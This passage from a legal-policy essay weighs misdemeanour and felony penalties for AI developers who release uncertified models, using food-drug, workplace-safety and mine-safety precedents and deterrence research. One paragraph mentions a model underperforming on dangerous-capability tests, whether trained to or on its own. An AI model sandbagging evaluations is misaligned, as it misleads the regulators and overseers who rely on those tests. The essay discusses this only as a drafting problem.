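An AI felony that depends only on repetition or harm is still open to challenge under *Wulff*. But in *United States v. Marschall* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a felony that required a previous conviction and no proof of knowledge. Richard Marschall, who had lost his licence to practise naturopathy in Washington State, advertised a "Dynamic Duo" of garlic and larch products on Facebook in March 2020 as a treatment for viral infections. He sold a set to a Food and Drug Administration agent posing as a customer frightened of Covid. The jury found the products misbranded, partly because they were missing from a required federal list. Marschall had been convicted in 2017 of shipping misbranded drugs, so the new offence was a felony, and he received eight months in prison.

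Marschall argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the labelling was false, or was at least reckless about it. The court disagreed, because the misdemeanour required no mental state and Congress had added only a previous conviction to make it a felony, while expressly requiring an intent to defraud or mislead for the alternative felony. The court also described the earlier conviction as a "functional substitute" for a mental state, because Marschall himself had learned from it that he was working in a heavily regulated field. The two cases did not have to involve the same drugs. The lawyer Steven Boranian (2023), who writes about drug and device litigation, was uneasy, calling felony convictions without proof of intent or even knowledge "an even bigger deal" than ordinary ones.

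This precedent would help prosecutors of AI companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. But the court's reasoning doesn't extend to a felony that depends only on harm. Unlike a previous conviction, a death after release can't have warned the accused before he acted, and it doesn't show what he knew when he released the model.

An AI statute could also face a constitutional problem that the bird law avoided. Courts are now more willing than the Sixth Circuit was in 1985 to read a mental state into a regulatory crime, as the Supreme Court did in *Staples*. If an AI felony didn't mention a mental state, a court could probably save it by reading one in. But the misdemeanour would need express strict-liability wording, and if that wording also governed the felony, a court could not add a mental state and would have to decide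 whether the felony was constitutional. The drafter should therefore limit the strict-liability wording to the misdemeanour and state the mental element of each felony separately.

### Which facts must a jury decide?

In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the maximum prison term. The same rule applies to maximum fines. If knowledge raised the maximum for an unlawful deployment from one year to three, jurors would have to decide whether the defendant had that knowledge. The same would be true if the maximum depended on whether a report was deliberately false or whether the model caused a death. A defendant who pleads guilty can admit these facts instead.

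The exception for previous convictions is narrow and may not last. The Court established it in 1998 but conceded in *Apprendi* that this was arguably a mistake (Congressional Research Service, *Erlinger v. United States*). In *Erlinger*, the Supreme Court (2024) called the 1998 decision an "outlier" and limited the exception to the fact of a conviction. Judges could no longer decide whether a defendant's earlier crimes had taken place on different occasions, even though the answer often depends on dates in court records. The government sided with the defendant (Justice Department, *Reply Brief for Respondent Supporting Petitioner*), so the Court appointed a lawyer to defend the old practice. In July 2026 a federal public defender in Texas asked the Court to abolish the exception (Itoh, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

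Prosecutors of a repeat AI offender should therefore put the previous conviction to the jury, including whether it became final before the new release. Jurors who hear about an earlier crime may be more likely to convict, but the two sides can agree to limit what the jury hears. In Marschall's case, the two sides agreed on a short statement giving the date and nature of the 2017 conviction, and the jurors apparently did not learn of another conviction from 2011.

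The verdict form should have separate questions for the misdemeanour and for the extra fact that makes it a felony. If jurors agree that a company deployed a model without a certificate but doubt that its chief executive knew, they can still convict him of the misdemeanour if he had the authority to prevent the release.

### A second release without a certificate

A felony for repeat offenders would apply less often than it seems under a rule like the one in food law, which requires the earlier conviction to be final before the new offence. Suppose a company releases an uncertified model in March 2028 and its conviction becomes final in June 2030. A second uncertified release in 2029 would be another misdemeanour, and only an uncertified release after June 2030 would be a felony. A company that updates its models weekly could release more than a hundred versions between March 2028 and June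 2030.

The rule would also apply separately to each defendant. Food law refers to "a conviction of him", so a company's record would not turn its new chief executive's first offence into a felony. An executive's own conviction would still count against him at his next employer.

Congress could base this felony on strict liability, as it did in food law, but requiring knowledge or recklessness would be safer. A company with one conviction could rarely claim that it had never thought about certificates, so prosecutors would lose few cases. The requirement would protect a company that made a second clerical error, and the statute's validity would no longer depend on whether a court followed *Marschall* or *Wulff*.

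Written notice would often be more useful than waiting for a conviction. If the agency wrote to tell a company that its model had no certificate and the company kept selling it, prosecutors could prove knowledge with a copy of the letter. "Knowingly" should refer to the facts, not the law, as the Senate committee described the 1998 change for hunters. During the *Engler* argument, the government accepted that a seller who honestly believed his talons were plastic would have a good defence. A manager who honestly believed that the verifier had issued the certificate would have a similar defence to the felony, but one who knew there was no certificate and thought the law did not require one would not.

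### Release after an adverse internal evaluation

This felony needs its own mental element, because a bad test result makes the release worse only if somebody knew about it. The Clean Water Act's endangerment crime is a useful starting point, but its requirement of "imminent" danger would be hard to apply to AI, because a developer may know that its model can help an amateur make a pathogen without knowing whether anyone will try, or when. The AI version could instead apply to a person who knowingly deploys a model without a certificate and knows that the model scored above the legal limit on one of the statute's tests.

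The reference to listed tests matters because developers run many evaluations and almost every model does badly on some of them. If any worrying result could expose staff to a felony charge, they would have a reason to run fewer tests or record the results vaguely. A clear limit reduces that problem, but a company might still avoid a listed test so that nobody could know the result. It would then have no certificate and would be guilty of at least the misdemeanour. If its executives knew they were releasing the model without a certificate, they would be guilty of the ordinary knowing felony.

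Knowledge is also harder to prove against an executive than against the company, because American courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. If a researcher saw the result and didn't report it, the company might be guilty of the felony while the chief executive was guilty only of the misdemeanour. The Clean Water Act's rule on individuals would be fair here. An executive who approved a release should not be convicted of the felony because of an email he never received, but if he arranged not to receive such emails, jurors should hear about it.

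### A falsified safety report

A crime of deceiving the regulator should apply whether or not the developer deploys the model. A developer that sends a verifier invented test scores has undermined the certificate system even if it later cancels the release. Prosecutors should have to prove that the statement was false, that the accused knew it was false, and that it mattered to the decision. Without the knowledge requirement, an engineer who copied a figure into the wrong column could be convicted of a felony.

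The Clean Water Act's ban on tampering with monitors also has an AI equivalent. A developer might train a model to do badly on dangerous-capability tests, or submit a weaker model than the one it intends to sell. The statute should name both practices, because a company could do either without making a false statement. But a model might also underperform on tests without anyone at the company having trained it to. The developer would then not have knowingly made a false statement, and if it relied in good faith on the resulting certificate, it should not be guilty of the misdemeanour either.

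### A mass-casualty event

A mass-casualty event is the worst basis for a felony that does not require proof of fault, even though it creates the strongest public demand for a felony. Guilt would depend on which company's model an attacker happened to choose, as it would under a misdemeanour based on harm. If that company's certificate had lapsed for two days because of a clerical error, the lapse might not have contributed to the deaths, since without the error the same model would have been on sale with a valid certificate.

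The Supreme Court has allowed heavier sentences for consequences that the accused did not intend. In *Dean v. United States* (2009), it upheld a longer sentence for a bank robber whose gun went off by accident. But Dean had chosen to rob a bank with a gun. An AI felony should likewise require that the accused at least knew the model had no certificate. Prosecutors should also have to prove that the deaths would not have happened without the model, and that the model would have failed the skipped tests. Without that last requirement, a death could turn a paperwork violation into a grave felony.

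With those requirements, Congress could justify a maximum well above three years. The superintelligence bill's 20-year maximum does not require a death, but according to *Reason* it does require at least recklessness. If a company didn't know about the lapse, Congress could increase the fine but keep the crime a misdemeanour, as the general fines statute already does when a misdemeanour results in death. A company can't go to prison or lose the right to sit on a jury, so several of the concerns in *Wulff* would not apply.

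### Would the felony become a bargaining tool?

Critics could fairly object that prosecutors would use the felony mainly to obtain guilty pleas to the misdemeanour. When the Supreme Court considered plea bargaining in 2012, about 97% of federal convictions came from guilty pleas. Suppose an executive's lawyers put the chance of a felony conviction at 20% and the likely sentence at five years. His expected sentence is one year in prison, while a plea to the misdemeanour might bring only probation. He would probably accept the plea even if he thought the evidence of knowledge was weak. He would also avoid the lasting effects of a felony record, which Higginbotham stressed in *Engler*. The plea could then count as a previous conviction and make his next violation a felony.

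Prosecutors could reply that an executive in this position is usually guilty of the misdemeanour anyway. If the model had no certificate and he had the power to stop the release, a jury would convict him of the misdemeanour even if it acquitted him of the felony, so he gives up less by pleading guilty than someone with a complete defence. A grand jury would also have to approve the felony charge, and under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should bring charges only if the admissible evidence will probably support a conviction. But defendants can't enforce that policy in court, and grand juries seldom refuse to indict.

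The reply is weaker when the executive has a real defence, for example that the law did not cover the model or that he was powerless to stop its release. Courts need to hear such arguments to settle the limits of a new statute, and they can't if every defendant takes a deal. Federal rules let a defendant plead guilty and still appeal a specified pretrial ruling, but only if the prosecutors and the judge consent. Congress could remove the need for prosecutors' consent when the dispute is about whether the statute covers a model. Requiring a mental state for the repeat-offender felony would also help, because an executive who accepted a quick plea would not face a felony conviction for an honest mistake years later.

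## What happened when workplace-safety law capped its crime at a misdemeanour?

Federal prosecutors have seldom used the main workplace-safety crime, which Congress capped at a misdemeanour in 1970. An employer who kills a worker by wilfully breaking a safety rule faces at most six months in jail for a first offence. The Labor Department counts about 137 criminal cases in the half-century after 1970, when hundreds of thousands of people died at work. The low maximum sentence is probably one reason, because prosecutors with limited time favour felonies. But the crime is also hard to prove and the government has few people to investigate it, which would have limited prosecutions even if the maximum had been higher.

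### A wilful violation and a death

Section 17(e) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act (29 U.S.C. § 666(e)) makes it a crime for an employer to "willfully" violate a safety standard if the violation causes an employee's death. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and six months in jail, rising to $20,000 and one year after a previous conviction. A second fatal violation is therefore still a misdemeanour, whereas food and drug law makes a second offence a felony even if nobody is hurt.

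The proposed AI misdemeanour would require neither wilfulness nor a death. With a one-year maximum, an executive whose company let a certificate lapse by mistake could face twice the jail term of an employer whose wilful breach of a safety rule killed someone. Defence lawyers would surely point this out, and the best reply is that Congress set the workplace maximum too low.

Uhlmann (2008) makes that case in *Prosecuting Worker Endangerment*, drawing on his seven years as head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section. He helped prosecute Allan Elias, who owned a fertiliser plant in Idaho. In August 1996 Elias sent workers to clean cyanide-laced sludge out of a storage tank, ignoring their requests for safety equipment and air tests. Scott Dominguez, one of the workers, collapsed inside and suffered permanent brain damage. Elias told firefighters that the tank held only mud,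 and later backdated a safety permit and gave it to inspectors.

A jury convicted Elias of three environmental felonies and of making a false statement, and the judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. But he hadn't committed a workplace-safety crime, because Dominguez survived. If Dominguez had died, a workplace-safety conviction would have added at most six months per count.

### How the cap came about

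The political fight over the 1970 Act was mainly about who would write and enforce the rules. According to MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, a Labor Department history, unions wanted the department to do it, while business groups backed President Nixon's plan for a separate board. Nixon's bill would have penalised only wilful, flagrant violators, and critics said employers would be tempted to ignore the standards until an inspector came. House and Senate negotiators adopted the more liberal Senate bill almost unchanged. The Senate's only significant concession was to drop a power to close plants in imminent danger, so the short jail term doesn't appear to be a last-minute concession to business.

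MacLaury doesn't discuss the jail term, which may not have seemed remarkable in 1970. Uhlmann points out that violations of 1970s environmental laws also began as misdemeanours. Congress made those crimes felonies within about ten years, because federal prosecutors generally save their resources for felonies, but it left the workplace crime a misdemeanour.

General sentencing law did raise the possible fines, but the jail term stayed the same. The *Historical Notes* of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, explain that the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 classified the crime as a Class B misdemeanour. Under the general caps on fines, a company now faces a fine of up to $500,000 for a death, instead of $10,000.

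A fine can go even higher if it is based on the victim's loss. McWane, a pipe manufacturer with one of the worst safety records in the country, paid $250,000 in 2002 after a worker was crushed to death at its plant in Tyler, Texas. Three years later it pleaded guilty over a death at an Alabama foundry and paid $4.25 million, because it agreed to a fine based on what a civil court might have awarded the family. Uhlmann doubts that prosecutors could have obtained that sum if the company had contested it.

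### The record since 1970

By 2008 prosecutors had brought 68 cases under the Act, and the defendants had served a total of 42 months in jail. About 341,000 people had died at work over the same period. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, counted 88 cases and 100 months in jail by 2013, compared with 204 months for Elias's sentence alone.

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, publishes an annual report called *Death on the Job*. *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the U.S*, a summary of the 2024 edition by ASSP, a society of safety professionals, gives the total as 137 cases "referred for prosecution", so some may never have reached court. If the three counts are comparable, the rate rose from fewer than two cases a year before 2008 to four or five a year afterwards.

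Prosecutions are still very few compared with deaths from work. The 2026 edition of the AFL-CIO's report says that 5,070 workers died of traumatic injuries in 2024 and about 135,000 of occupational diseases, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. It also found that the current administration had made no criminal referrals under the Act, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in April. *Civil and criminal penalties*, a page from TRAC, a Syracuse University project that tracks federal cases, showed two prosecutions in the 2026 fiscal year by August. That count covers all the crimes in section 666, including lying in safety records and warning employers of an inspection.

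Many workers die in road crashes and other accidents in which the employer broke no rule, so prosecutions are better compared with the deaths in which OSHA found a wilful violation than with all deaths. *AFL-CIO takes aim at OSHA*, a 2005 report in the trade magazine ISHN, gives 1,242 such cases since 1982 and only 16 convictions that led to jail, though other convictions may have ended in fines. Even if all 68 cases brought by 2008 came from this group, prosecutors would have charged only about one in 18.

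### Charging something else

Uhlmann attributes the shortage of cases mainly to how prosecutors divide their time. A US Attorney's office also handles drug crimes, gun crimes and a wide range of regulatory offences. A workplace death can take as long to investigate as a serious fraud, but a conviction brings at most six months in prison. He writes that prosecutors sometimes accept a guilty plea to a misdemeanour but rarely start a complex case when a misdemeanour is the most serious charge they can readily prove.

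His own team made this kind of choice in the Elias case. The Act's ban on knowingly false statements in safety documents covered the backdated permit, but the maximum sentence is six months. The prosecutors instead used the general federal law against lying to the government, which carries up to five years, and Elias received all five for that count. The proof was much the same under either law, so the difference in penalty is the obvious explanation for their choice.

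The Justice Department later recommended this approach to every federal prosecutor in a memo, *Prosecutions of Worker Safety Violations*. Yates (2015), who wrote it as deputy attorney general, suggested that unchanged penalties might explain why prosecutors brought only a handful of cases a year, with three in 2013. She urged them to add charges that often accompany safety violations, such as false statements, obstruction of justice and environmental crimes, which carry maximum sentences of 5 to 20 years. The department also moved responsibility for workplace cases to its environmental crimes section and arranged for the Labor Department to share cases with it. Yates still gave the maximum fine as $10,000, although general law had allowed much larger fines for decades, so the higher fines had evidently done little to change how prosecutors saw the offence.

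Substitute charges help only when the employer has also lied or polluted. An employer who sends a worker into an unsupported trench and then tells inspectors the truth has probably committed no other federal crime, even if the violation was wilful. Prosecutors would have a similar problem with a developer that openly released an uncertified model. If the statute had no felony for knowingly releasing such a model, they would have to search the company's emails and investor statements for a lie.

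### Don Blankenship's year in prison

A case against a chief executive had exposed another weakness of this approach two weeks before Yates sent her memo. On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. The Fourth Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Blankenship* (2017), describes how closely Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, followed the mine. Inspectors found 549 violations there in 2009, many involving poor ventilation and a build-up of combustible material, and he received daily reports of the citations. A senior safety official warned him about the risks. The employee in charge of the mine told a grand jury that Blankenship considered it "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines" than to comply.

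The separate mine-safety statute also makes wilful violations a misdemeanour. Unlike the 1970 Act, it doesn't require a death, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that Blankenship caused the explosion. They charged him with conspiring to violate mine-safety rules and with felonies that included lying to investors about Massey's safety record. After a six-week trial, the jury acquitted him of the felonies and convicted him of the misdemeanour conspiracy. Conspiracy to commit a federal crime normally carries up to five years in prison, but if that crime is a misdemeanour, the sentence can't exceed the misdemeanour's maximum.

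In April 2016 the judge imposed that maximum, one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. PBS's *Ex-coal chief gets one year prison term for mine explosion* (2016) reports that she also ordered a year of supervised release. Prosecutors had complained about how short the maximum was, according to Good Morning America (2016). They had spent years on the investigation and trial, in which the defence cross-examined a single witness for nearly five days. Few prosecutors' offices would put that much work into a case for a one-year sentence without 29 deaths and the prospect of a felony conviction.

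Blankenship's appeal also weakens the argument that wilfulness is nearly impossible to prove. His lawyers argued that the government had to show he knew his conduct would break the rules and was unlawful. The Fourth Circuit upheld an instruction that let jurors convict if he acted with reckless disregard for whether a violation would follow. The ruling concerns mining law and binds only the federal courts in five states, but it shows that a chief executive's memos and daily reports can be enough to prove wilfulness.

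### Bills in Congress and felonies in the states

Senator Edward Kennedy's 2007 bill, the Protecting America's Workers Act, would have raised the maximum sentence from six months to ten years and extended the crime to violations that cause serious injury, according to Uhlmann. Kennedy had introduced similar bills in the two previous Congresses, but neither received a committee vote.

Higher criminal penalties for workplace violations had their best chance of becoming law after the Upper Big Branch explosion. In July 2010 a House committee voted 30 to 17 to approve them as part of a mine-safety bill, according to ISHN's *Opposition mobilizes to OSHA reform passage* (2010). Republicans complained that the majority had shut them out of the process, and the bill never became law. A recent version of the Protecting America's Workers Act would introduce felony penalties for knowing violations that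 cause death or serious injury, and would apply them to corporate officers and directors as well, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' fact sheet *Protecting America's Workers Act*.

Even the reformers have not asked for strict liability. Uhlmann would replace "wilful" with "knowing", so that employers couldn't plead ignorance of the rules. He would also punish violations that put workers in danger without injuring them, but he insists that prosecutors should not treat accidents as crimes. He bases guilt on the risk an employer takes and how well the employer understands it, whether or not anyone dies. An AI misdemeanour would also punish an uncertified release before it did any harm, but regardless of what the developer knew.

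Some states go further than federal law. California's Labor Code makes employers and managers who control the workplace criminally liable for wilful violations that cause death or permanent or prolonged impairment. Prosecutors can charge the crime as a misdemeanour or as a felony with up to three years in prison, and a corporation can be fined up to $1.5 million. After an employee died in an industrial oven at a Bumble Bee tuna plant in 2012, Los Angeles prosecutors charged the company and two managers with felonies. The company settled for $6 million and one manager pleaded guilty to a felony, but neither manager went to prison.

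State prosecutors can also use ordinary homicide law. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 1989 that the federal Act did not prevent a state from prosecuting employers under its general criminal code. The effect of a weak federal AI offence would similarly depend on whether states could still enforce their own laws. The statute would need to expressly preserve that power, since several AI bills before Congress would override some state rules.

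### How much does the cap explain?

The legal elements explain much of the low count. Most deaths at work don't involve a provable wilful violation, and since the crime covers only "employers", it may exempt the middle managers who know most about unsafe conditions. But these limits don't explain why prosecutors took up so few of the 1,242 deaths in which OSHA had already found wilfulness. Some of those cases would have failed in a criminal court, because a civil finding needs less proof than a conviction, but it is unlikely that 17 out of 18 would have.

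Another explanation is a shortage of investigators. OSHA's inspectors are not criminal investigators, whereas the EPA has agents who specialise in crime. The Center for Progressive Reform says OSHA and its state counterparts refer few cases, and that prosecutors often prefer cases they think are easier to win. Political will matters too. In a 2025 order on regulatory crime, the present administration told prosecutors to concentrate on knowing violations that cause significant harm. Wilful fatal violations fit that description, but the administration had made no referrals by April 2026.

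People who argue that felonies would help usually cite environmental law. According to ASSP, the EPA opened 199 criminal cases in 2023 alone, more than the workplace Act has produced since 1970, though an opened case isn't yet a prosecution. Environmental law has felonies, but it also differs from the workplace Act in other ways. Most of its crimes require only knowledge of the facts, they don't require a death, and the EPA has its own criminal investigators. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from longer sentences.

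Food and drug law separates some of these factors, because its basic crime is a misdemeanour that requires no proof of fault. Prosecutors do use it, including against John Park, Endo and Family Dollar. This suggests that prosecutors may keep using a misdemeanour that is easy to prove, even if they neglect one that is hard to prove. But Endo's plea was part of a much larger settlement, which also fits Uhlmann's observation that prosecutors accept misdemeanours more readily than they pursue them.

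Proving a certificate was missing would take much less work than reconstructing how a miner died. But a one-year maximum sentence would still discourage prosecutors from starting a long investigation into who approved the release and why. A felony for knowing violations would give them a reason to investigate.

Congress should also fund criminal investigators in the AI agency, since Uhlmann thought even the FBI had too little time for workplace crime. Congress could borrow a rule from California, where the state regulator's investigators must send their findings on workplace deaths to a prosecutor unless they see no legally sufficient evidence of a crime. The AI agency could have the same duty for every uncertified release, and could publish each year how many cases it referred and how many of those prosecutors declined.

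## Would a misdemeanour charge change what AI executives do?

A misdemeanour charge would probably change what executives do if prosecutors were likely to win a conviction against an executive who released an uncertified model, and if a conviction ended her career in the industry. The length of the jail term matters much less. Research on corporate crime gives only weak support for deterrence by punishment alone, and no study has tested an offence quite like this one. The offence could also make companies more secretive, though basing guilt on a missing certificate reduces that risk.

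### The arithmetic of deterrence

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. The law deters a person when p × C is greater than G, where p is the chance of conviction, C is what a conviction would cost him personally, and G is what he gains from the offence. Becker converts every cost into money, and counts jail as lost earnings plus the value the person places on his freedom, so the same sentence usually costs a rich executive more than a poor thief.

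Suppose a company has finished a model but its verifier needs three more months. The chief executive can wait or release the model now without a certificate. Releasing now would earn her $5 million from a bonus and a higher share price (all figures here are invented). A conviction would bring the maximum fine of $100,000 and a one-in-five chance of three months in jail. If she would pay $10 million to avoid three months in jail, that risk costs her $2 million. She would also lose her job and any prospect of a similar one, which she values at $30 million. A conviction would therefore cost her $32.1 million, so she will wait if she thinks the chance of one is above about 16%.

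| Assumption | Chance of conviction | Cost of a conviction | Expected cost | Enough to outweigh $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors are as inactive as in workplace-safety law | 1 in 18 | $32.1 million | $1.8 million | No |
| The same, but with the jail term doubled | 1 in 18 | $34.1 million | $1.9 million | No |
| Prosecutors pursue most uncertified releases | 1 in 2 | $32.1 million | $16 million | Yes |
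| The same, but she keeps her career | 1 in 2 | $2.1 million | $1 million | No |

Doubling the jail term adds only about $110,000 to the executive's expected cost, which depends almost entirely on the chance of conviction and the loss of her career.

The calculation is different for a founder with a large shareholding. If she owns 2% of a company worth $500 billion, and an early release raises its value by 1%, she gains $100 million. A conviction that cost her $32.1 million would not outweigh that gain, even if it were certain. If the court also took away the $100 million, the chance of conviction would still have to exceed 76% to deter her. But a founder might care far more about running the company than a salaried executive would. If she would pay $1 billion to stay in charge, and a conviction would remove her, about a 10% chance of conviction would be enough to deter her.

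A certificate rule should make conviction likely for a public release, because the regulator can check its register on launch day. Internal use is much harder to detect. Congress could make detection more likely by paying informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Prosecutors would also have to charge individuals, because an executive has little to fear if she expects her company to plead guilty in her place. Endo and Family Dollar both pleaded guilty as companies.

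### What the research has found

Research on ordinary crime supports the emphasis on the chance of conviction. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He relies on five studies he finds convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records had no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, offending hardly fell when young people turned 18 and began to face adult courts. In a national survey, young men knew their risk of jail had gone up at that age, but there was no convincing evidence that they behaved differently. California's "three strikes" law did reduce arrests by about 20% among people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious conviction, though the cost of imprisoning them probably far exceeded the benefit. In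 a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave them a powerful reason to pay.

A misdemeanour's short jail term is therefore not a great weakness if the threat is credible. Executives should also be easier to deter than the people in these studies, because they take legal advice, make decisions over weeks, and have a lot to lose. Nagin notes that the informal consequences of an arrest, such as lost social and economic standing, may be far worse than the formal sentence.

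The evidence on companies is less encouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, covered 265 studies. Some used official records of violations, while others asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Of the review's 25 average effects for different kinds of law, punishment and regulation, sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong.

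Punitive sanctions had no consistent effect on individuals or companies. Across 11 comparisons of individuals, the average correlation between punishment and obeying the law was 0.029, so punishment explained less than 0.1% of the variation. Studies without statistical controls tended to find more deterrence, which suggests that some of the apparent effect came from other causes. Only combinations of measures had a consistent effect, and it was small, with correlations of about 0.1. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), a later version of the analysis covering 58 studies, found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure with a significant effect.

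These averages are a poor guide to an AI offence. Nearly half of the effects in the Campbell review concerned environmental crimes, 30% financial crimes, and fewer than 1% consumer safety. Most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies, and few of the studies could establish whether the punishment came before the change in behaviour. If regulators punish the worst companies most, a study that compares companies at one moment may find more offending among those punished. But the review gives Congress a reason not to rely on a criminal penalty without inspectors.

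### Laws that punish managers personally

South Korea's chief executives face more legal risk than those in most countries. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, they can face prison and fines of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000) if a serious accident happens at a company with an inadequate safety system, according to the International Bar Association's *Country Updates* (2024). Construction deaths then fell by 19%, from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024. However, the Korean news site Bizhankook links the fall to a recession. Its figures show that construction's share of all fatal accidents at work dropped from 53% to 47%, which means deaths in other industries stayed at around 300 a year. If the law had pushed chief executives in general to improve safety, those deaths should have fallen too.

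Korean executives may not expect a severe sentence. The Korea Employers Federation, which wants the law revised, counted 31 cases decided in about three years, according to Asia Business Daily. Courts convicted the defendants in 29 of them but suspended the sentence in 23. Roughly 1,800 workers died in that time, about 60 for every ruling, although the law did not cover smaller firms at first and some cases were still under way.

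Several Australian states have made industrial manslaughter a crime. The law professor Rick Sarre, in *Why industrial manslaughter laws are unlikely to save lives in the workplace*, expects such laws to have an important symbolic effect but doubts that they will lower death rates by themselves. Owners of small firms have been the easiest to prosecute under them. In a Victorian case from February 2024, the sole director of a stonemasonry company was driving the forklift that crushed a worker, according to the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Review of industrial laws across Australia*. The court gave him two years of community supervision with 200 hours of unpaid work and ordered him to take a forklift course. In New South Wales, prosecutors won only four cases under the most serious category of safety offence after 2012, all against companies, according to the NSW Parliament's *Industrial manslaughter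 laws*.

These laws are only a limited guide to AI because they apply after an accident. A construction company's chief executive can't know which of her sites will have a death, so the threat is remote on any given day. But an AI executive would have to decide to release a model without a certificate, and she would know at the time that she was committing a crime.

A closer comparison is the certification of company accounts. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify financial reports personally, and wilfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated accounting estimates less after the Act, but did more to reach profit targets by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending.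 The Enron scandal and new audit rules came at about the same time, so the effect of certification is hard to isolate. The first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005.

An AI executive might react in the same way, obeying the certificate rule but moving the risk somewhere the rule doesn't apply, which is not the change in behaviour Congress wanted. She could keep her strongest model for internal research if the statute covered only public release, or train a model with just less compute than the threshold.

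### What a conviction costs beyond the sentence

A company can pay an executive's legal bills, and often her fine as well. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer's criminal fine if she acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe her conduct was unlawful. An executive convicted without proof of fault will often meet that standard, so strict liability makes the fine easier to shift onto shareholders. Congress could prevent this by copying the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to pay fines imposed on their officers. A jail term, unlike a fine, cannot be shifted to the company or an insurer.

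The two executives sentenced to three months in jail in the DeCoster egg case (*United States v. Austin DeCoster*, Eighth Circuit, 2016) had years of warning. Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, a growing number of the company's salmonella tests on hens and barns came back positive, but it tested its eggs only once before July 2010. The family had already got rid of the bacteria at its Maine farms by following consultants' advice. In 2010, about 56,000 Americans fell ill after eating contaminated eggs. Inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters in one building. Employees had also falsified safety records and bribed a federal inspector.

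The DeCosters said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. Each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and the judge fined them $100,000 on top of the jail terms. The Eighth Circuit cited earlier cases in which courts had allowed prison terms of three and nine months for similar offences.

The Quality Egg case is poor evidence that the threat of jail deters executives. The DeCosters did not test their eggs before shipping them, even though the misdemeanour had existed for more than 70 years. Before the outbreak they had little reason to expect a prosecution.

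For drug industry executives, the consequences outside the courtroom can be worse than the sentence. The D.C. Circuit's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, senior executives at Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin. Employees had promoted the drug as less addictive than its competitors, and the company pleaded guilty to a felony. In 2007 the three men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, admitting that they had the authority to prevent or correct the false claims. The judge fined each of them $5,000, gave them probation and 400 hours of community service, and ordered them to give up about $34.5 million of their pay, an average of $11.5 million each.

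The Department of Health and Human Services then excluded them from federal health programmes for 20 years, which in effect barred them from working for any company that supplied those programmes. It later cut this to 15 years because they had helped the authorities combat abuse of OxyContin, and then to 12. The executives argued that an exclusion which could end their careers was unfair for an offence that did not require a guilty mind. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that the government may refuse to deal with officers who could have prevented a fraud against it and didn't. But it ordered the department to reconsider the length. The law's normal period is three years, and the longer exclusions the department had cited all involved felonies or people sentenced to custody for fraud against Medicare, the federal health programme for older people.

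Excluding executives has a practical advantage over penalising the company, because patients can still get its drugs. But removing the three Purdue executives did not reform the business. In 2020 an affiliated company, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to federal felonies, including a conspiracy that it admitted had begun in May 2007, the month the executives entered their pleas.

The same threat would be weaker in AI, because drug companies sell a large part of their output through federal health programmes, whereas AI developers earn most of their money from businesses and individuals. The government can bar a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, after a conviction that shows a lack of business integrity, but it isn't clear that a conviction over a missing certificate would qualify. A Clean Water Act conviction, by contrast, automatically stops federal agencies from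 awarding contracts for work at the offending site until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that the company has corrected the problem. An AI statute could include a similar rule for the uncertified model and its successors.

Congress could also bar a convicted executive from the industry directly. In the United Kingdom, when someone is convicted of a serious enough offence connected with managing a company, a court can disqualify them from running any company for up to 15 years. An American version might stop a convicted executive from approving releases at any frontier developer for three years.

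Banning convicted executives from the industry could make the jail term harder to defend. The Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' sentences partly because a misdemeanour would not gravely damage their reputations, and it noted that the record showed no further civil sanctions against them. If a ban followed every conviction automatically, defence lawyers would argue that this reasoning no longer applied. Congress could reduce the problem by letting the agency decide on a ban in a separate hearing, where an executive who had taken care could keep her career. She would still have reason to fear a conviction, but less reason to fear one for an honest mistake.

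### Are AI leaders different?

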